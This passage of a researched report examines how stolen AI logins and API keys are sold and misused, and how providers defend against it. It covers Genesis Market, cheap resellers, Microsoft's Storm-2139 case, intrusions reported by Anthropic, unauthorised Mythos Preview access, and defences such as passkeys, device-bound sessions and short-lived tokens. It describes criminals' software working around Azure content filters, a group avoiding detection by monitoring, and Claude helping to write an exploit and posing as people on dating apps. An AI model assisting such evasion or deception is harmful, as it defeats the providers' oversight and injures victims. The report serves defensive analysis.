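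Fifty-eight per cent of the profiles that sold did so on the first day, and the chance of a sale was negligible after the sixth. The researchers estimate that up to about 700 profiles sold a day, and that first-day sales over the whole period came to between 20,000 and 28,000 profiles, worth $540,000 to $715,000. The average asking price was about $21, and the profiles that sold cost about $26 on average.

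Buyers cared more about the victim than about the number of accounts in the profile. North America supplied 12 per cent of the profiles but 35 per cent of the sales, and purchases were strongly linked to the victim's browser and operating system in the study's statistical model. The number and type of stolen logins explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in what people bought. This may not carry over to AI accounts, since the study predates ChatGPT. Someone who wants to use an AI model cares about the account's subscription or spending limit, rather than the owner's wealth, which matters to a thief who wants to empty a bank account.

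The quick sales don't prove that stolen logins stop working within a week. Buyers may have taken the most attractive profiles first, and many old ones never sold. Campobasso and Allodi suspect that buyers wanted fresh data because it was more likely to work, but they say their sales model doesn't test this. The count of days also starts when a profile was listed, not when the malware took the data.

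Even so, if a provider cancels a stolen session a week after it goes on sale, almost every likely buyer may already have paid. Listings could give an earlier warning. On this market, they showed which websites a profile had logins for, so an organisation could look for its own login page without buying anything, though it would often have only about a day to respond.

### What became of these markets

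The two studies gave the market a pseudonym, but Campobasso's *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale* (2024) identifies it as Genesis Market. In an April 2023 operation by the FBI and police in many countries, investigators seized eleven of its domain names and police arrested almost 120 people. Investigators also obtained information on about 59,000 user accounts, according to The Record's *Genesis Market gang tries to sell platform after FBI disruption*. Since 2018, Genesis had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers, containing over 80 million credentials, according to the US Justice Department's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

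A dark web copy of Genesis Market stayed up because its servers were in a country the police couldn't reach. But criminal forums banned an account that seemed to belong to the operators, as they tend to do once the police have compromised someone. That June the operators put the business up for sale, including its software and servers. The Record's *Genesis Market sold to anonymous buyer despite FBI disruption* reports that they later claimed to have found a buyer.

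Genesis's main competitor stopped listing new logs immediately after the raid, The Record reported, but it later resumed. The security firm Rapid7 counted more than 180,000 logs for sale there in the first half of 2025, most of them from three sellers. Campobasso and Allodi estimate that Genesis listed about 98,000 profiles during the 161 days they studied. A log is a cruder product than a Genesis profile, but stolen data was still being sold in large quantities after the best-known shop closed.

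The trade has since become more scattered. Flare's *State of the Dark Web in 2026* (2026) describes forums splitting up, Telegram channels multiplying and infostealers shifting towards employees' work logins. Flare sells monitoring of these places, so it has a commercial interest in describing the trade this way. None of these later sources tracks individual sales as Campobasso and Allodi did, so we don't know whether AI logins sell as quickly as Genesis profiles did.

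### Why AI access sells for a fraction of its price

Using the best models heavily is expensive, and somebody who uses a stolen account doesn't get the bill. Kirk reports that sellers offer access for up to 70 to 90 per cent off the usual subscription price. Some buyers have other reasons, such as living in a country the provider doesn't serve or wanting to hide who they are. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike says in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* that criminals have bought and resold stolen AI logins since ChatGPT became popular in late 2022.

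At the cheap end, a buyer rents access to somebody else's subscription and uses it alongside the original owner. The security firm eSentire found an advertisement for "shared" ChatGPT Plus accounts at $6.99 for a month or $34.99 for a year, which is less than $3 a month. The seller promised to sell each account only once, which makes sense because the owner is then less likely to notice and change the password.

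Other sellers deal in keys. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one who offered to broker keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The seller was new to these markets, but the posts quickly drew interest, and other users endorsed the service. Advertisements like these aren't good evidence that the goods exist. Rapid7 (2026) found that copies of a notorious criminal chatbot shared no code with the original and were often thin layers over ordinary commercial models.

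The bigger operations sell a connection instead of an account. They forward the buyer's requests through a pool of accounts or keys, much as the proxy services in the distillation cases did. Anthropic says criminal brokers supply these pools with stolen keys and session tokens, which the resellers replace as they run out.

Okta examined one such service, which charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token. Its operators said on their website that they pooled cloud accounts that came with free credit for new customers, which was $100 on Amazon's cloud. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

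At those prices, an operator earns $5 to $15 by reselling a $100 credit, so it needs many accounts and has to get each one very cheaply. This explains the interest in automated sign-ups. A stolen key with no spending cap is worth much more. One software architect in Kirk's article got an unexpected bill for $25,000. Reselling all that usage at the same rates would have earned the thief between $1,250 and $3,750, so the victim would have lost about seven to twenty times what the thief gained.

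A steep discount doesn't prove that the access is stolen. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain in which some people register accounts in bulk, others provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and a few study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods have changed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which covers an investigation by the researcher Zilan Qian, also reports stolen credentials, the substitution of other models and the sale of customers' prompts as training data. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, mentions access obtained through free trials, badly protected customer-support bots and sometimes stolen payment cards. None of these reports gives the share of the supply that comes from each source, so we can't tell how much the discounts depend on theft.

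*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether buyers get the model they paid for. It identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Of 24 models tested across three of the services, 11 failed a check designed to recognise a model by its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the unofficial ones.

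In November, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). In the first round, answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The team could check the account balance at one of these five, and it had charged for the extra tokens, which can offset a low price per token.

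Neither study investigated whether the accounts behind the services were stolen, and some of the companies that Wu and colleagues tested may be legitimate businesses. But any such service can read everything that passes through it. Wu and colleagues found no malicious content in 3,332 answers, though in the first round four services returned commands for the buyer's software to run even though the request had forbidden them.

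### The reseller that robbed its customers

A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model. The software it gave them also installed a program that stole any Anthropic logins they already had, and the group sold those logins to other resellers.

Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which criminals set up websites that claimed to offer discounted access to several companies' models. Visitors downloaded what looked like a popular coding tool, often an imitation of Claude Code. The program collected all the credentials and signed-in sessions on the computer, including those unrelated to AI services. As with the infected Claude customers, resetting the account didn't help, because the program sent the criminals the new session too.

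The provider's checks would all have passed, because the real owner was signing in on their own computer. The owner may also be slow to report the theft, because they were trying to get around the provider's terms when it happened. An employee who tries a discount service on a work computer can expose the company's accounts as well as their own.

### Are vetted accounts sold separately?

None of this research contains evidence that criminals advertise accounts with trusted access or charge a separate price for them. The closest example is Anthropic's report of intruders trying to reach restricted models, which describes no listing or price.

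This is weak evidence that nobody sells them. The programmes only started in 2026, and none of these researchers were looking for vetted accounts. Sellers may also not know which of their accounts are vetted. The program that Okta found sorts tokens by service, and the listings that Campobasso and Allodi studied named websites without describing the accounts. A vetted security researcher's Claude session could be in the same folder as a student's, at the same price, and the buyer would only discover the difference when the model answered a question it would normally refuse.

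Sellers could learn to tell valuable accounts from ordinary ones. Okta found that 17.7 per cent of the signed tokens in the dump it studied contained readable personal information, such as a name, phone number or email address, and a work email address can show that somebody works for a security company. *Where is Dmitry going?* argues that Telegram channels suit only low-value goods. If that is right, a seller who recognised a valuable account might not advertise it there, and researchers who study free dumps and open channels would be unlikely to see it.

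## What have people done with stolen AI access?

Thieves have used other people's AI access to make sexual images of celebrities, break into political organisations and look for unreleased models. Only a few cases are public in any detail, and most of what we know comes from the companies whose models the thieves used. In nearly all of them the thieves had API keys, not browser sessions like those that malware copied from Claude customers in August. The exception is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which reportedly began with a contractor's own access.

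### Storm-2139 and the Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate content that its rules prohibit. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), submitted to a federal court in Virginia, alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images.

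Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels, and users made the images. Many were sexual or misogynist pictures of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the seven users in the lawsuit did not appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules. Presumably they wanted ordinary pictures without becoming Microsoft customers.

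Microsoft had several controls meant to keep strangers from making those images. It sells the service only to customers who meet its eligibility criteria, who must give accurate names and contact details. Filters screen prompts and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and another step rewrites prompts to make them safer. A monitoring system looks for customers who keep triggering the filters, and Microsoft staff can read the prompts it flags.

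The eligibility check failed as soon as the group had a key. Most Azure services accept a key by default as proof of identity, so each of the group's requests counted as coming from a customer who had met the criteria. Microsoft advises customers to use its keyless login system for live products, or else to monitor their keys and replace them regularly. The service is also supposed to deliver results only to an address that the key's owner has specified, but the group's software could change that address.

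The filters evidently blocked some prompts, because the software told users when this happened. The software also tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts. Microsoft says these features helped the group work out how to get around its safeguards. Without a count of blocked prompts, we can't tell from the thousands of images how often the filters failed.

Microsoft was already running something like a trusted-access programme. Only customers it had approved could take full control of the content filters. Some could also get approval to turn off abuse monitoring, and Microsoft then stored none of their prompts, which it otherwise keeps for up to 30 days. A thief with the key of a customer approved for both could have used a model with weaker filters, and Microsoft would have had little to investigate. The group tried to get around the filters, so most of its keys probably came from ordinary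 customers.

When Microsoft confirms abuse on a customer's account, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain. If a thief is using the customer's key, the email goes to the victim, who can then cancel the key. But a victim who misses the email may lose the service because of the thief's abuse.

Microsoft said in its complaint that it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data. When it announced the amended complaint, it said the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources. Both accounts could be true if the group got only some of the keys from public sources.

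Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024), almost five months after discovering the misuse. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January, members of the group began to blame one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. One email claimed that a single proxy service had more than 3,500 users, but its writer was accusing rivals and offered little proof. Other people posted the lawyers' personal details online.

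In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case of a criminal investigation, and said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in several countries. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later list of the company's actions against cybercrime, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no arrest or judgment in this case, though it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two others.

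The security news site teiss reports that Microsoft also revoked the unauthorised access, and that the group seems to have targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google as well. The complaint partly supports this, describing a version of the group's software built for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and other versions that worked with several companies' models. Customers who lost access to Microsoft's models could therefore have switched to another company's if the group had keys for it.

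### Three intruders who ran on other people's keys

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes three hacking operations that used stolen AI keys. GTG-50014, the group behind the first, consists of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. In several break-ins, they took the victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers, then switched to using those keys for their own work.

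One group of attackers used a single stolen key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed a company that runs an online identity service, and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already broken into. One member kept building a shop for stolen payment cards, which posed as a French police website.

The group's largest thefts were much bigger than this. It took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic doesn't connect these thefts to the three-week key. The group also had its own accounts, which Anthropic banned, so it could probably have carried out many of the same attacks without stealing AI access.

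Banning those accounts did not cancel the victim's key. Anthropic doesn't say who cancelled it or whether the owner noticed anything during the three weeks, but it says it worked with victims to deal with the threat.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for political reasons. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supply their software. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist had written a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked, and spread requests across the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic.

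The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a platform that manages political campaigns, including people's political opinions. The stolen material also included records of party donors and members, student applications, some of them from children, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

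The hacktivist combined this with data from older breaches, including national health identifiers, and built a search engine on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement the hacktivist opposed. Cancelling the stolen keys would not help these people, because the data was already public.

GTG-50020 stole data from hotel-booking and financial companies before it turned to AI companies. In one case, it wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes. After the group tricked one AI vendor's test environment into revealing the vendor's keys, its software automatically switched from the group's own keys to the stolen ones, which the group used to continue attacking that vendor and other targets.

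The group's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways, and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a stolen key carries only its owner's permissions, so stealing a vendor's keys would not have helped unless that vendor had early access to the model. If so, the group would have done better to look for the few people who already had access, and it may eventually have realized this.

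### What a stolen key is worth to an attacker

Anthropic says that people who steal AI credentials gain loot, compute and cover. Loot is what brokers and resellers will pay for the key. An intruder who breaks into a company for its customer data can therefore also sell any AI key they find, even if they have no use for AI.

Compute is the work that the model does at the account owner's expense. It matters more for the newer kind of attack than for an occasional question to a chatbot, because running many AI agents for a long time can be expensive. In all three operations, several agents worked in parallel for hours or days, searching for weaknesses and sorting stolen data.

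Stolen access gives an attacker cover because the provider's records show the owner's name instead of the attacker's. With a stolen key, the attacker doesn't have to open an account, which would require an email address and a means of payment that investigators may be able to trace. If a company's software already sends thousands of requests a day, a few hundred more may not stand out either, especially when the thief divides the work among several keys, as the hacktivist did.

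Stolen keys hide an attacker only temporarily, since Anthropic did work out that the same hacktivist was behind requests on many customers' keys. But in the meantime, a provider that acts on the first signs of an attack may suspend an honest company whose key was stolen.

Any paying customer's key would have given the thieves the same benefits. The three groups used the ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so none of them needed a model with fewer restrictions. Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can sign up for those models, so the stolen keys saved the thieves money and hid them, but gave them no capability they couldn't have bought. A vetted customer's credentials would also give a thief permissions that aren't for sale, and may be the only way to get access to a restricted model.

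### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

A handful of members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April.

Bloomberg also saw documents, and SiliconANGLE reports that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account. This is good evidence that the group could use the model, but the evidence about what they did with it is weaker. The claim that they avoided cyberattacks comes from the same unnamed person, and a demonstration can't show what they did on other days.

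Bloomberg is also the only source for how the group got in, which it reports was through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor and a guess at the model's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps to train AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes it as a guess at the model's web address.

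Anthropic confirmed much less. Its spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its internal systems. In these early statements, Anthropic didn't confirm who the users were, how they had found the model or what they had asked it.

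They also left open when the access ended. Bloomberg reported that the group was still using the model when the story came out. The announcement had come earlier that month, so the access had lasted up to three weeks by then. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests it may have learned of the group from journalists, although it could have known more than it said.

Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos Preview but, if Bloomberg's account is right, did not control which people could reach it through them. The contractor's login seems to have let the group into a vendor's systems, where they apparently needed only to guess the model's address. A server that checked each user's permission for each model should have refused them even with the right address. The Next Web criticises Anthropic for relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls, which is fair if nothing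 checked that permission.

The number of people with legitimate access was probably also a problem. David Lindner, the head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 chosen companies, so a leak "was bound to happen". For example, if each of 2,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing their access in the first month, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them would do so. Lindner also said that if a random forum had got in, China must already have done so, but that is a guess, and his only evidence for it is the ease of one break-in.

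The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that the group avoided hacking partly so that Anthropic wouldn't detect them. If this is true, monitoring deterred the group from the uses that Anthropic feared most, but it also made them harder to find. An impostor who asks only harmless questions looks like any other user, and could begin asking harmful ones at any time.

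The AI Track reports that the same source told Bloomberg the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this in the statements quoted by eWeek, SiliconANGLE and the other outlets.

### How much of the problem the known cases cover

The public record is short on timing, and none of these cases has public dates for both ends of the exposure window.

| Case | Access used | Known duration | What is public about how it ended |
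|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Keys of several Azure customers | Start unknown; Microsoft found the misuse in July 2024 | Microsoft revoked access and seized a website |
| GTG-50014 | One key from a victim's software supplier | About three weeks | Anthropic banned the group's accounts and contacted victims |
| GTG-50029 | Several exposed keys in rotation | A month | Anthropic disrupted the campaign but doesn't say how |
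| GTG-50020 | An AI vendor's keys for several providers | Unknown | Anthropic disrupted the activity but doesn't say how |
| Mythos Preview | A contractor's access at a vendor | Up to three weeks, and still going on 21 April | Anthropic opened an investigation |

The two known figures for stolen keys, three weeks and a month, are long compared with the time it takes to sell stolen logins. Campobasso and Allodi saw most of those sales happen on the first day. Both figures come from cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable. Such cases would leave out keys that owners cancelled within an hour and keys that somebody is still using undetected.

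Most people who steal AI access probably want to sell it or use it for free. The resellers described earlier need a constant supply of accounts and keys, but no source gives a count of thefts by purpose. Anthropic warns that the cases in its report are not typical misuse. The intrusions above therefore show how bad the consequences can be, but they can't be used to estimate how often a stolen key is used in an attack.

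Resale and harmful use also overlap, because a reseller doesn't need to know what its customers are doing. One operation in the same Anthropic report ran more than 20 versions of a dating app in which three out of four profiles were Claude pretending to be a person. Over two weeks, the model sent about 2.36 million messages to users, who paid to keep talking. The operators got their access through resellers in China. Anthropic doesn't say that this access was stolen, but resellers of stolen access may have similar customers.

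Providers' reports are also likely to overrepresent conspicuous abuse, because companies are more likely to notice it than ordinary use of stolen access. Microsoft found Storm-2139 because the group was making prohibited content. The three users whose pictures broke no rules were discovered later, during an investigation that had started for a different reason. A person who uses a stolen key to write school essays triggers no content filter, and the key's owner may see only a slightly larger bill.

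In its report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. One case gives this explanation some support. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's security skills by training on its answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought were less well protected.

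However, Zhipu was trying to collect training data, not break into anyone's computers. Criminals also had other reasons to stay away from these models. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, so few people could have misused it, and the cases above show that Opus and the smaller models were good enough for a lot of crime. The safeguards also can't explain an absence of misuse by vetted customers, since customers are vetted so that some safeguards can be relaxed for them.

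Providers could also have missed some misuse of stolen accounts. A request for a working exploit is suspicious on an ordinary account, but it is normal for a penetration tester with wider access. If a thief took over the tester's account and made the same request, the request alone would not reveal the theft. Providers are therefore likely to be worst at spotting impostors on the accounts where an impostor could do the most damage.

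There is no public case of a thief taking over a vetted account. How strongly this suggests that such hijackings are rare depends on how likely each one is to become public, which nobody has measured. Suppose the chance is one in five. If there had been three hijackings so far, the chance that we would have heard of none would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If there had been twenty, it would be about 1 per cent. The lack of public cases would then be good evidence against many hijackings, but almost no evidence against a few. If each hijacking had only a one in fifty chance of becoming public, the chance that we would have heard of none after twenty would be about 67 per cent.

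The Mythos Preview case suggests that the lower figure may be closer to the truth. It became public because somebody talked to a journalist and gave a demonstration. A criminal who had taken over a security researcher's account would have no reason to do either, and the researcher might not know. If the researcher did find out, they would have to tell the provider, and the provider would have to decide to publish, before the theft became public.

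The programmes are also new, and thieves have had little need for them so far. During the period Anthropic's report covers, an intruder could do a great deal with an ordinary key and an ordinary model. If the safeguards on general models improve, some intruders will move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did. Others may start looking for accounts whose owners have already passed the checks, which would make data stolen from security professionals' computers more valuable.

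## Can a stolen login or key be made useless?

A thief was able to use one stolen Claude key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using several others. Providers can shorten these periods by making credentials expire sooner. They can also design credentials so that a copy doesn't work without something else, such as a chip in the owner's laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic now require vetted customers to use some of these protections, but their strictest rules cover logins and API keys. The browser sessions that infostealers copy are less protected.

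### How a passkey proves itself without revealing a secret

When a customer types a password, the secret itself goes to whatever page is asking for it. A fake page can collect it, and if the customer uses the same password on two sites, a thief who steals it from one can log in to the other. A passkey never sends its secret. When the customer registers, their phone, laptop or hardware key creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. Every later login has four steps:

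1. The site sends the browser a random number, the challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the page that asked for it.
3. The customer approves by touching or unlocking the device. If the device has a private key for that address, it uses the key to calculate a signature that covers both the challenge and the address.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

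For example, using tiny numbers, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the challenge is 4. The device multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The site multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which is the challenge it sent. Someone who intercepts the 16 can't use it again, because the next challenge will be different. If it is 5, the right answer is 14. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are far too long for that. Most passkeys use a different formula, but it also lets a site check an answer with the public key without being able to produce one.

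Phishing fails because the browser supplies the address in step 2, and a fake page can't change it. The device has no key for the fake address, so it signs nothing. Password reuse is no longer a problem either, because the device creates a separate key pair for each site. A thief who copies a site's database gets only public keys.

Many passkeys can be copied because phones and password managers sync them between a customer's devices. Someone who breaks into the syncing account may get the passkeys. A hardware security key keeps its private key in a chip that doesn't release it.

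Even a hardware key doesn't show customers everything they are approving. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group stole email from at least eight organisations by starting logins on its own machines and persuading victims to approve them on the real sign-in pages. The site's address is correct, so a passkey would still work.

### Protecting the requests that follow a login

A passkey does not protect the session token that the site issues after step 4, because the token is a separate credential. The FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, says that criminals are turning to stolen tokens because passkeys have made simpler attacks less effective. Long-lived tokens that work on any machine are worth the most to sellers.

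The simplest response is to shorten sessions. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an optional setting that makes customers sign in more often, though it doesn't give the new session length. Customers can also see their active sessions and end them. They get an email when somebody logs in, but a thief using a copied token may not trigger one because they don't need to log in.

A newer method, Device Bound Session Credentials, ties the session to the computer without the customer noticing. When the customer logs in, the browser has the computer's security chip create a key pair, and the site stores the public key with the session. The site then issues a short-lived cookie. To renew it, the browser must answer a challenge with the private key, which can't leave the chip. If each cookie lasts ten minutes, a stolen one works for five minutes on average, and the thief can't renew it.

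*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), a post on Google's security blog, explains that the method needs a chip because no software can reliably stop sophisticated malware from copying cookies from the browser's files and memory. Google used to look for stolen sessions after the theft, but persistent attackers could often evade this detection.

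Applications outside the browser can use Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The login service puts a fingerprint of the application's public key into the token, and the application signs every request with the matching private key. The server rejects any request that has the token but not the right signature. This is stricter than the browser method, under which a copied cookie can work for a few minutes. But if the application keeps its private key in an ordinary file, malware can steal both the key and the token.

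An allowlist restricts access to known network addresses rather than a known machine. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes one for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, which blocks requests from any other address "even if the user has valid credentials". A thief can get past an alarm for unusual locations by routing traffic through another computer, but to get past an allowlist, that computer must be on the customer's own network. Allowlists suit companies with fixed addresses better than a lone researcher who works from home and cafés.

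### How far device binding has spread

Google is the main adopter of DBSC so far. According to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), it has been on by default since May for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and administrators can't turn it off. Gemini users on Chrome for Windows should benefit too. Google had announced a Mac version but gave no date.

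Elsewhere, each site has to add support for device binding to its own servers, and Okta wrote after its August study that it was still "early days". Neither OpenAI's description of Advanced Account Security nor Anthropic's guide to its programme for security professionals mentions device binding. A vetted researcher may therefore log in with a hardware key and still get a session that a thief can copy.

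Google says it has seen "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but gives no figure. Some thieves may have moved to unprotected sessions. The thousands of unexpired Google tokens in the free dump that Okta examined don't establish that the protection is failing, because an expiry date doesn't show whether a token also needed a chip to work, and some of the data was months old.

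Neither Google nor Okta describes criminals defeating device binding. Criminals did get around Chrome's earlier cookie encryption and could then steal decrypted cookies that worked anywhere, but with device binding, what they steal soon expires.

A site can also lose the protection by accident. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes adding it to Report URI, a web-security service, where two faults turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones "while everything appeared to be working". Chrome can also do this by design. According to Google's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, if the browser's privacy settings block the short-lived cookie, Chrome uses a long-lived cookie if the site has issued one, and that cookie is an ordinary bearer token. A provider could catch such problems by copying a cookie to another machine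 and checking that it fails.

Another gap is single sign-on, which lets many employees open a range of outside services with one company login. Ackerman and colleagues say they are still extending the standard to keep the outside service's session tied to the device the employee used for that login.

### Replacing API keys with short-lived tokens

A program can't touch a hardware key, so it needs another way to prove its identity. Workload identity federation uses the customer's cloud platform, which already identifies the programs it runs. The platform gives a program a short-lived, signed statement of its identity. The program sends this to the AI provider, which checks the signature and the customer's rules about which programs may use the account, then returns an access token that also expires soon. Because both credentials are temporary, developers have no permanent key to leave in public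 code.

Anthropic made this available across the Claude API in June (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). A token lasts an hour by default, and customers can choose anything from a minute to a day (Anthropic, *Workload Identity Federation*). It also can't last more than twice the time left on the signed statement, except that every token lasts at least a minute. With the default setting, no token outlives the statement by more than half an hour, so a thief who copies the statement can't use it to keep access for long after it expires.

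OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an equivalent for its API and a beta version for its coding tool, Codex. API customers can also choose a certificate-based version, in which the program must present its certificate with every request. A copied token is then useless without the certificate's private key.

A company that switches from API keys to federation may still be using its old keys without knowing it. If Anthropic's software finds both, it uses the key and gives no warning, whereas Codex uses federation. With either product, a stolen old key keeps working until somebody cancels it.

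The tokens are also only as trustworthy as the system that confirms the program's identity. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that a long-lived secret "one hop upstream", such as a permanent cloud password that can produce identity statements, can undo the benefit. Anthropic's misuse report describes one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. It describes another who copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's company login service, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. An intruder with full control of a customer's cloud could probably use it to issue identity statements for their own program.

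### What OpenAI and Anthropic now require

These are the main login and key requirements for each level of vetted access:

| Access | Login | Keys and sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals (OpenAI) | Advanced Account Security with at least one hardware key | Shorter sessions |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Single sign-on, which the organisation must enforce | API keys from an approved project |
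| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | As for Daybreak Red | API requests only from approved network addresses, by default |
| Defense Access until 14 December 2026 (Anthropic) | Multi-factor authentication | API keys that expire within seven days |
| Defense Access from 15 December 2026 (Anthropic) | Phishing-resistant authentication | No API keys |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices | No API keys |
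| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on devices | No API keys |

OpenAI moved its deadline for individuals twice and made the requirement stricter. In April, it said that people using its most permissive security models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June. That setting accepts passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. By August, OpenAI wanted hardware keys on every individual Daybreak account from 1 September. Its current rules gave existing members until 1 October. OpenAI doesn't explain the changes, but members needed time to buy and register a key.

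OpenAI can check this requirement itself. When a member registers a hardware key, the device sends signed information about its model, and OpenAI rejects keys that it can't identify or that could release their private key. A member who later removes the key or turns off Advanced Account Security can lose Daybreak access. This also limits what a thief can do with a hijacked account, because turning off the setting to bring back password login and email recovery could end that access.

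Advanced Account Security isn't available for company-managed accounts. In April, OpenAI let organisations attest that they had phishing-resistant login instead. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI now tells organisations to enforce single sign-on. The employer then controls the login, so its security depends on how well the employer has set it up.

Anthropic enforces its rules on API keys through the Claude Console, where API customers manage their access. A workspace with Defense Access stays inactive until it meets these rules, and from 15 December its programs will have to authenticate with a method such as federation. The application for the two higher tiers asks organisations to attest that they replace API keys every week, but the Console requires them to turn keys off altogether, so the stricter rule applies at least there.

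Anthropic's guide doesn't list a hardware key as a requirement for individuals, although their accounts can be used to access Mythos models. Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login from 15 December, but the guide doesn't describe how Anthropic will check this for people who apply on their own.

### How much time a short-lived key leaves a thief

A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life will work for another 3.5 days on average. With such a key, the thief who used one key for about three weeks would have had a sixth of that time on average, and at most a third.

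A credential also has to expire in much less time than an attacker needs. The three-hour cloud takeover gives a rough idea of how fast a skilled intruder can work, although the stolen token in that case wasn't an AI key.

| Life of the credential | Average time left when stolen | Chance of at least three hours left | Chance it still works a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 3.5 days | 98% | 86% |
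| One day | 12 hours | 88% | 0% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |

A weekly limit on a credential's life stops long campaigns but leaves plenty of time for a quick one. Tokens that expire after an hour do much better against a fast attacker, but a customer who sets the longest life Anthropic allows, a full day, gives up most of that advantage.

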